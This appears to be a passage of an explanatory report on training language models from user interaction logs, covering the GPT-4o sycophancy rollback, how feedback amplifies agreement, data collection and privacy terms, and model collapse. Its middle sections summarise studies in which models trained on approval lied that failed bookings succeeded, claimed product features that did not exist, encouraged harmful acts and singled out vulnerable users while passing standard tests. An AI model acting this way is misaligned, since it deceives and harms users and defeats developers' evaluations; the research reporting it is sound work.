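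The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't include an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

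Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests looked good, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users and later described this as "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because ratings had helped both to train the model and to test it, the test was poorly suited to finding a flaw that the ratings encouraged.

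### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in feedback can grow during training. Consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and suppose for simplicity that the reward model gives every agreeing answer one score and every correcting answer another. If g is the agreeing score minus the correcting score and s is the strength of training, then:

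odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(s × g)

If a model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and g is 1, training at strength 1 raises this to about 40%, and at strength 2 to about 65%. A model that agrees only 1% of the time rises to about 3% at strength 1, so a model that reliably gives the right answer is much less affected. If correcting answers score higher, g is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy.

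Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated more candidate responses and picked the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

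Interaction logs may be more biased than paid annotation towards answers that agree with a user's mistake, because users rate answers to their own questions and a paid annotator may not share their mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on such logs are more sycophantic as a result, but they haven't tested this.

But most sycophancy probably doesn't come from feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models were trained on ready-made preference datasets, not their own users' ratings, so the result doesn't rule out that the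 ratings OpenAI used contributed to sycophancy. But it suggests that a developer who stopped using ratings would still have a sycophantic model.

### From flattery to manipulation

Five months before the GPT-4o withdrawal, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that training on user feedback could produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

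In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that supported this. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

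Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users open to this kind of manipulation, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise and encourage these users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers chose the simulated reactions partly to bring out such behaviour, so these results don't show how often it would occur with real people. Apart from the GPT-4o episode, the most direct evidence from real users has since come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a user's belief that the government was following them. Claude seldom introduced these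 beliefs and usually validated what the user had already suggested.

Conversations with this kind of potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Williams and colleagues had simulated this incentive, although the finding doesn't show that ratings caused Claude's behaviour. Regret was also a poor safeguard. Some users immediately regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, but most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held them. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people who regret something later may never return to the conversation to say so.

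### Ways to correct the signal

One remedy is to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but had to rely on the assistant to find out which products had it. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one.

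When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised their ratings while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Liang and colleagues then showed customers a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Ratings and true value then rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured the new method. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect, because the assistant can't improve them by making false promises.

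Interaction logs sometimes contain real outcomes, such as returned goods or cancelled bookings. Cursor and Tencent already use a short-term outcome when they check which code people keep. Kongsilp suggests that such actions would also avoid the problem of politeness, since a customer who gives up doesn't buy anything. The drawback is the delay, which may be weeks for a purchase and years for career advice.

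A second remedy is to check the result independently, with software or with experts. Software can check a database to see whether a booking exists, but judging quality from the conversation alone is much harder. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, and this worked less well than they expected. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful advice, but the model could still learn to give it from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false success but began to talk users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let experts' concerns block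 a release even when users' reactions look good.

Developers can also ignore unclear reactions. Kongsilp's third judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and accepted the attempt only if that verdict was favourable. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. Four of its five WebShop runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the level reached with true outcomes.

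By day 60, however, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The judge accepted only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the models trained on true outcomes had. That may be why the four models declined, but Kongsilp didn't test it. A company with millions of users could discard most reactions and still have plenty left, so the shortage of lessons matters most for a model that learns from one person.

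The last remedy is to limit how strongly the model trains on approval. Meta's moderate version gained fewer hearts than the aggressive one but lost much less helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. In the simplified example above, a penalty of 1 would cancel the bias and keep agreement at 20%. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement with them, and the model may learn to exploit mistakes in the detector.

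### Which logs are informative

A reaction is most useful when the user could see the result they were reacting to. By that standard, common kinds of log differ a lot:

| User's reaction | What the user could see | What the reaction is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a shorter or more formal text | The whole text | What this user wants |
| Keeps or rewrites suggested code | Usually, whether it runs | Whether it works for now, but not whether it is secure |
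| Thanks an agent for a booking | The agent's message | Whether the message was convincing |
| Cancels or returns a purchase | The product or booking itself | Whether something was wrong, though not always with the agent's work |
| Approves an unfamiliar fact | How plausible it sounds | Very little about accuracy |
| Approves personal advice | How the advice feels | Very little about its consequences |

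The same person can be a good judge on one subject and a poor one on another. A pharmacist's correction of a chatbot about a drug interaction is valuable evidence, but the same pharmacist's thanks for tax advice may be almost no evidence that the advice was right. Most logs don't record what the user knew, so a developer has to infer it from the conversation or check the answer some other way.

A user's request can be useful even when their reaction is misleading. A developer can take a real customer's request to cancel a flight, have a model try to fulfil it in a copy of the booking system, and score the result by whether the model cancelled the flight.

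## Whether interaction logs stay human and prevent collapse

Premise 4, that interaction logs stay human enough to supply what generated text has lost, is only partly true. People probably still write most of their own chat messages, but those messages are short and make up the smaller part of a log. Developers can learn from them what people want now and what has changed in the world. But the messages contain little long-form writing and very little in small languages, so they can't replace much of what collapse would remove first. Users also choose between a model's answers, but retraining on those choices makes the model's output less varied unless the developer keeps original data in the training mix.

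### How much of a chat log people write

The model writes most of the words in the best-known public chat collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, compared their collection with LMSYS-Chat-1M and with ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share:

| Collection | User's tokens per turn | Model's tokens per turn | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 296 | 441 | 40% |
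| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 216 | 24% |
| ShareGPT | 94 | 348 | 21% |

A few very long messages raise these averages. Half of ShareGPT's prompts have about 65 tokens or fewer, and 95% have no more than 1,400, according to *CASTILLO* (2025). Messages are even shorter in *EduWild* (2026), a collection of chats with bots that teachers set up, where users typically wrote five to nine words at a time.

Many of the long messages probably contain pasted text. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) reports a search of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that found about 18,000 English opening messages, after allowing for mistakes, in which a request accompanied a block of material, such as a contract followed by a question about one clause. The search wasn't designed to measure how common pasting is, and it couldn't show whether a person or a model wrote the pasted material. Users also paste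 some texts repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues found that users had sent seven well-known jailbreaking prompts a total of 9,845 times.

### Programs and agents as users

Some prompts in interaction logs are sent automatically, with nobody typing them. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that 39% of conversations in a later and larger version of WildChat began with a template, defined as the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations. The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, was an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. Another, with 44,000, was a request for synthetic data showing different styles of thinking. A developer who trained on all of WildChat as human data would therefore also be training on text that someone had generated for training.

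The 39% isn't an exact measure of automation, because a person can paste the same instructions every day and a program can write a different prompt each time. Many of the templates appeared in sudden bursts after September 2024, so a developer could remove most of them by looking for repeated openings.

Messages written by autonomous agents would be harder to remove from the logs. If someone's shopping agent negotiates with a shop's chatbot, models write both sides of the conversation. There is no good count of such conversations, but surveys offer a rough comparison. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autonomous agents made up no more than 1% of respondents on most survey platforms.

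A small experiment shows why a larger share of model-written text would matter. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three models from different companies a shared pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. After 60 rounds, models had written 90% of the pool, and the distance in meaning between their average answers had fallen by about three-quarters. The researchers never retrained the models, so the narrowing came entirely from what the models read.

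### How often people let a model answer for them

The best measurements of people passing off a model's work as their own come from studies of crowdworkers, who complete small online tasks for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise texts. Using keystroke records and a detector of model-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

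Later research suggests that model use varies greatly with the platform and the task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in summer 2025 and suspected model use by over 80% of respondents on Mechanical Turk, but under 10% on Prolific, a rival platform. They relied on signs such as pasting and could not confirm their suspicions. When they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, model use fell, but so did the quality of the answers.

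Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence, because 408 Prolific workers shared their ChatGPT histories. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on at least one study. But they had used it on only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate hadn't risen in more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the researchers couldn't see the workers' use of other chatbots.

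Crowdworkers produce paid annotation rather than interaction data, and they have more incentive than chat users to let a model write for them. A crowdworker who is paid per survey can save time by having a model answer, while a chat user who wants a shorter summary gains little by asking a second model to write "half that length, please". Chat messages are therefore probably human-written more often than crowdworkers' answers on the worst platforms.

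Work email and forum posts are more exposed to model-generated text, because people often use a model to write them. People can also use a model to choose answers. About half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed responses, so a click doesn't prove that a human made the judgement.

### People who write more like models

People may be picking up habits from models even when they write every word themselves. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who observed that people had become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that writing with an AI assistant changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, makes different people's work more alike, and can shift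 their opinions when the assistant is biased.

This evidence shows the direction of the change more clearly than its size. A change in vocabulary also matters less than a loss of information, since a nurse who has started to write "delve" can still report a new side effect. But the drift does make users a less stable source than an archive of books scanned in 2015, because users' writing can keep changing as they read models' answers every day.

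This may not matter much if we treat users as part of the network Wu and colleagues describe, where even an indirect link to a stable source is enough to prevent collapse. Users learn from the model, but also from old books, their neighbours and what they see around them. Agents that read only each other's output have no such link.

### What the human part adds as new text

A developer could keep only the users' side of the conversation. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) recommends something similar, on the grounds that the prompts are valuable by themselves and newer models can write new answers to them.

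The public collections are far too small to replace web text. WildChat's first million conversations contain about 780 million user tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. But if a large chatbot's users sent a billion messages a day, at between 70 and 296 tokens each, they would produce 15 trillion tokens in about two to seven months. Many of those tokens would be pasted, repeated or private, but the largest developers would still have plenty of text.

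User prompts would lack variety of form. Zhao and colleagues tested how broad a range of requests WildChat covers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on the opening prompts from each of several collections, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. Excluding copies trained on the collection being tested, the WildChat copy did best on two of the four other collections they discuss and came close to the best on the other two. Real users therefore seem to ask for most of what researchers think to include, and more. But the test only compared prompts with other prompts, so it didn't show that a model could learn from them how to write a biography or a court judgment.

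People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. A chatbot's log may contain thousands of questions about failing gearboxes and very few explanations from mechanics, who have no reason to explain gearboxes to a chatbot. Drafts are an important exception, because someone who pastes in an essay for editing gives the developer writing that may not exist anywhere else, provided that a model didn't write it.

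### Choosing between a model's answers

Users can also influence training without supplying any text, by choosing which of a model's outputs to keep. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when a developer repeatedly trains on the outputs users pick.

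Ferbach and colleagues give each output a score r for how much people like it, and assume that users pick an output with probability proportional to e^r. They prove that the average of e^r rises after every round until all the outputs have the highest available score. The rise is larger when the outputs differ more in appeal, but those differences vanish as the process continues.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model writes in a common style 90% of the time and a rare style 10% of the time. Users see random pairs of answers, and when the two styles differ, they choose the common one 60% of the time. If q is the rare style's current share, its share of the winners is:

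q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.4

The first term covers pairs where both answers are in the rare style, and the second covers mixed pairs, where the rare style wins 40% of the time. With q = 0.1, the sum is 0.01 + 0.072 = 0.082, or 8.2%. A model trained on those winners produces the rare style 8.2% of the time, and another round reduces this to 6.7%.

The outcome changes if the developer adds original data, in which the rare style still has its 10% share:

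| Original data in each training set | Rare style after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the first row, the rare style disappears even though users liked it nearly as much as the common one. The 60% could also mean that 60% of users always prefer the common style and the other 40% always prefer the rare one. The arithmetic would be the same, and the model would stop producing the style that the 40% want. A developer could avoid this by adapting the model to each user instead of pooling everyone's choices.

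Selection doesn't always reduce variety in this way. If users had no preference between the styles, the rare one would keep its 10% on average, though the sampling errors that cause ordinary collapse would remain. If users chose the rare style over the common one 60% of the time, it would grow to 11.8% after one round. Users' choices can rescue a rare style that people like, but only while the model still produces it. Edits are more useful because a programmer who corrects a suggestion can add something the model would never have written.

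Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding original data keeps the model within a fixed distance of the original distribution, as long as the outputs users chose make up less than half of the training set when users choose between two options, or less than a quarter when they choose from four. The average of e^r still ends up higher than in the original data. They also tested this on an image generator with ten categories, using an image classifier in place of users. When they kept the pictures the classifier was most certain about, some categories crowded out others, although nobody had asked for any particular category. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose.

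### When users' tastes follow the model

These proofs assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Wei and colleagues instead simulated users whose tastes shift towards each round's output. If the developer trains only on the winning outputs, an early favourite can then become entrenched, because the model produces more of it and users come to like it more.

In one experiment, users began with a preference for aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training set consisted of original pictures, all ten categories stayed close to equal, whichever preference the users began with.

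Wei and colleagues prove that training with enough original data always leads to the same stable outcome. At the settings they used, the proof covers only training sets in which less than about one item in ten billion is generated, but in the experiments, training was stable even when 10% of the pictures were generated.

They also found that the choice of original data matters as much as the amount. They wanted four of the ten categories to each make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell below 8% when original data made up half the total and was spread evenly over the ten categories, but stayed above it when original data made up only a third and was weighted towards categories at risk. A developer who wants to protect rare material should therefore collect it deliberately, whereas ordinary chat logs mostly contain material that is already common.

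### Who is missing from the logs

Most people don't appear in chatbot logs. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population was using generative AI by early 2026, mostly in middle- and high-income countries. Even in the UK, where 58% of the public had used a language model, only 35% did so every week.

Heavy users contribute far more than their share of conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that even occasional WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among occasional WildChat users and 3.5% among occasional Copilot users, while questions about homes and cars made up 1.2% and 4.9%. Much of the research on learning from conversations used WildChat, so its results may not apply to ordinary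 people asking practical questions about things like home repairs.

More data from the same people doesn't fill these gaps. Copilot users' habits hardly changed over time, and the number of purposes they used it for fell by roughly 10–30%. The larger changes in the log came from new users, so a developer that wants more variety needs different people more than it needs more messages.

People with confidential work have the most reason to opt out of having their data used for training, and companies often pay for accounts whose data the developer won't train on. The logs developers can train on therefore probably contain few unpublished contracts or medical notes and little commercial code, which developers can't scrape from the web either.

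### Which losses logs can repair

Logs are best at showing what people currently want and how they ask for it, such as how they phrase a request to a coding agent in 2026. They can also contain new facts, because users mention that an update has broken a program, a form has changed or a bus route has closed, often before anyone writes a web page about it. A single user may be mistaken, so the developer still has to check such reports or wait until several unconnected people make them.

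Users' judgements of quality are useful within narrower limits. Users can steer a model away from bad answers where they can see the result, but their ratings can also teach it to flatter them. According to the selection results, the developer also needs original data from another source, because the answers users select are themselves generated text.

Logs can make up for only a little of the loss of long-form writing. If 95% of prompts have no more than 1,400 tokens (roughly 1,000 English words), even the longest ordinary messages are closer in length to a newspaper column than to a book. A developer who needs novels, textbooks or investigative reporting has to get them from archives, publishers or commissioned writers.

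Rare languages are a harder case still, because the logs contain little text in them. English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns and 78% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages in WildChat, but a language needed only slightly more than 100 prompts to be counted. At the average length, 100 prompts come to about 30,000 tokens, which is less than a short novel. Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic filters may also remove genuine but unusual language, so some of this text might never reach the model.

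A better chatbot might attract more speakers of these languages, but if a model writes poor Zulu, Zulu speakers who also speak English will probably talk to it in English. The developer will then collect even less of the Zulu it needs to improve the model.

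## How interaction data is collected

AI developers usually collect interaction data through consumer accounts, where chats are used for training unless the user opts out. Business accounts are usually excluded from training by default. The companies publish a fair amount about these settings, but much less about what happens to a message between storage and training. When ordinary chats don't contain what they need, some developers and researchers offer free access to models, pay for recordings, or record their own staff.

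### From the screen to the training set

Someone with a personal ChatGPT account might ask for help with a letter to their landlord about mould, and mention their street name and their daughter's asthma.

The company first stores the message. OpenAI keeps user content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. Companies may also record more than the message itself. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google also collects the user's general location, device and subscription details, and information from any apps they have connected to its Gemini chatbot.

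The account type and settings then determine whether the company may train on the message. OpenAI excludes temporary chats, business accounts by default, and new conversations by anyone who has opted out. It reduces the amount of personal information in the remaining data before training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

This step, called de-identification, removes or alters details so that a record no longer points to a person, but it is imperfect. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details before contractors read chats, and that the company acknowledges the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there isn't much context. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside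 reviewers. The letter about mould would then no longer be linked to the account, but its text might still include the street name.

Developers can also keep a de-identified chat after the user deletes it. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Once Google's reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, because the copy is no longer connected to the account.

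Sampling is the least documented step. Google says that people review "a subset" of chats, but doesn't say how large the subset is or how it selects the chats. If Tencent's coding assistant is typical, developers train on only a small sample of what they collect. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what data the companies remove or how they clean it.

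If a reviewer at Google does see a chat, they judge whether the reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. The letter about mould could then become a training example, with the tenant's request as the prompt and the reviewer's version as the answer. The reviewer's judgement could also help train a reward model, or the request could become a test question.

OpenAI doesn't disclose at which stage of training it uses people's chats, and it sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps them for training. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company keeps information in training data for as long as "reasonably necessary" and periodically reviews whether it still needs it.

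### What consumer terms allow

AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which tracks companies' official terms, found on 2 December 2026 that 15 of 27 AI tools trained on users' data by default. The 15 included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok.

Microsoft's position is less clear. AI Policy Log lists GitHub Copilot as training by default and Microsoft Copilot as not doing so. But *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) includes Copilot among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses. The two sources may refer to different products, because Microsoft uses the name Copilot for both consumer and workplace assistants.

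OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set out their terms in more detail. Anthropic's date from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and the Gemini terms below are those of May 2026:

| Chatbot | How to refuse training | How long the company keeps chats | What it may keep or use anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opt out in settings, or use a temporary chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 30 days for temporary chats | De-identified copies; chats needed for security or legal reasons |
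| Claude | Turn off training in privacy settings | Five years with training on; 30 days with it off | Feedback; chats flagged for safety review |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | 18 months by default with the setting on; 72 hours with it off | Feedback; chats that reviewers have already seen |

Paying for a personal account doesn't usually change the default. Anthropic's terms cover its paid Pro and Max plans as well as free accounts, and anoni.net's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between free and paid plans in Google's help pages.

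Opting out can also mean losing a feature. Gemini users who refused training by turning off Keep Activity lost their chat history, which gave people a reason to leave it on. In November 2026, Google announced that it would separate the two choices (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). The same update extends the storage period for people who keep no history from 72 hours to about two months.

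Google had introduced a similar condition earlier in 2026. It could train on people's activity in Search, Maps, Translate and other services unless they turned off their history entirely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. On 30 November, Google announced a separate training control in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). The control applies only to future activity and will take months to reach everyone. Google gave no reason for the change.

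Users who have opted out can still easily share their conversations by sending feedback. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats along with the report, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, even if the material is unrelated to the complaint. Reviewers may read this material, and Google may use it to improve its models and keep it for up to three years.

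Safety and legal checks are another exception to opt-outs. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Opting out stops only the last of these. Google's activity settings also don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

### Anthropic's change of default

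Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude users' chats only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Under the new terms, the company could train on users' chats unless they opted out. The change covered personal accounts, including when used with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The main reasons Anthropic gave for the change were that the data would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate, so that they flagged fewer harmless conversations. Users could already choose to share their data, although Anthropic presented the change as giving them a choice. The important difference was in what happened if they left the setting alone.

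New users saw the setting when they signed up. Existing users saw it in a pop-up window and had until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that date, they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. The terms applied only to new or resumed conversations, so an old chat was not used for training unless its owner resumed it.

TechCrunch and The Verge criticised the pop-up's design. It had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print below, a training switch that was on by default. Someone who clicked "Accept" in a hurry and left the switch on would also have agreed to training.

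Anthropic also emailed users about the change, and the pop-up made the setting harder to miss than if it had appeared only in a menu. But leaving the switch on is weak evidence that a person wanted to share their chats. The evidence would be stronger if the switch had been off by default, or if users had had to choose between two equally prominent buttons.

The switch also determines how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is five years for people who allow training and 30 days for people who refuse. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but this promise does not cover models it has already trained on them.

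The episode is some evidence that interaction data is valuable to developers. Anthropic already had a successful chatbot and could expect privacy-minded users to complain, but it still judged the extra chats worth the trouble.

### The people who read chats

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, sometimes after reading a whole conversation. Some of the prompts Cox saw contained sensitive personal information.

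The contractors don't see usernames, but according to Constantin, they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first and acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

A person who worked with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users knew that humans were reading their chats. OpenAI didn't answer when Cox asked where it had told users this, but pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI's current help page does mention that people may access chats and warns users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but few users are likely to read it before asking about their health.

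Anthropic confirmed that it, like OpenAI, uses human review for users who allow training, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google also tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

Project Lily combines interaction data with paid annotation by having contractors judge responses to users' requests. This avoids some of the problems with users' own ratings. According to Cox, the internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, and a contractor has less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery. The contractor may still not know whether the advice is correct. Users also lose more privacy than they would if only software processed their prompts.

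### Business accounts and APIs

Data from companies that buy AI services is usually excluded from training by default, unlike consumer data. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its API or its business, education and healthcare workspaces unless the customer agrees. An API lets other software send requests to a model, so a shop's customer-service bot might use one without the shop's customers visiting ChatGPT.

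Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its work, government and education products and its API, including when customers use Claude through Amazon or Google. Google said in 2025 that it didn't use chats from workplace Gemini accounts for training or human review.

Business customers can still choose to share data. OpenAI lets organisations contribute feedback, test data, fine-tuning data, or API requests and replies, and choose separately for each project. Sharing may lead to future models that suit their work better, but their competitors may benefit too. The organisation decides whether to share a message, even if an employee or customer wrote it.

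Which terms apply depends on the account, not on how confidential the text is. If a lawyer pastes a client's contract into a personal ChatGPT account with the default settings, OpenAI may train on it. If the same lawyer uses the firm's account, OpenAI is not permitted to train on it by default.

### Free models in exchange for logs

Academic researchers don't have millions of customers, so they have to offer people something in return for their conversations. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, to people who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Users didn't need an account. At the time, most people had to pay for GPT-4, so free access was obviously valuable, and the terms of the exchange were easier to understand than a typical chatbot's.

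But free access also affects who takes part, because it especially attracts people who want to send many requests or use a program to send them automatically. This may help explain why so many WildChat conversations begin with the same templates and why even its occasional users resemble heavy users elsewhere.

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, similarly gives visitors free use of leading models in exchange for data. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then learns which models they were. The vote provides a direct comparison, which ordinary chats rarely do. LMArena's terms allow it to share conversations with the companies behind the models and to publish some of them. Some of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from this site.

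Some visitors have a real task, but others test the models with riddles or jailbreaks. A vote on a riddle still helps rank models, but it reveals less about what people need from a chatbot in everyday work.

### Paying for calls and work samples

Other companies pay people to record activities that chatbot conversations don't capture. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 on Neon, an app that paid users to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users. The company said it recorded only the Neon user's side of calls to anyone else. Neon went offline within days of that report, after TechCrunch found a security flaw that exposed users' recordings and transcripts to other people.

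A caller can agree to sell their half of a conversation, but that half may still reveal a lot about the other person, as in "I'm sorry to hear about the divorce."

Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. The companies wanted the actual documents, spreadsheets or presentations rather than summaries, so that OpenAI could compare its agents' work with that of human professionals. The contractors were responsible for removing confidential and personal information.

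The contractor agrees to share the file and gets paid, but a former employer may own it and not know about the arrangement. The contractor also has to judge what the employer would consider secret. Employers can sell their own archives, but their staff may not have consented.

A finished spreadsheet is also less informative than a record of someone making it. The spreadsheet shows the final figures but not the formula they tried first or the colleague they asked for help. A developer who wants to train an agent to use a computer needs records of those steps too.

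### Meta's recording of its staff

Meta tried to get such records from its own employees. In April 2026 it told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots on their work computers, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta said that agents meant to do everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use them", such as how they move through a dropdown menu, and that it wouldn't use the data for anything else.

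Meta's employees had little say at first in whether they were recorded. When one asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. Meta paid them for doing their jobs and made recording a condition of using its equipment.

Meta also announced in April that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, and it made the cuts in May. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Employees therefore had an obvious reason to worry that the recording programme had them training their replacements, although none of this shows that the recordings were connected to the job cuts.

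More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that in early June Meta told staff they could pause recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Asking an employer for an exemption gives workers much less control than a switch in a chatbot's settings gives users, because the employer learns who asked and can refuse.

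Later that month, Meta paused the programme after sensitive employee data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Accounts conflict on whether Meta had trained any model on the recordings by then, so the programme provides no evidence of how much the recordings would have improved a model.

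## How interaction data is licensed and priced, and who is paid
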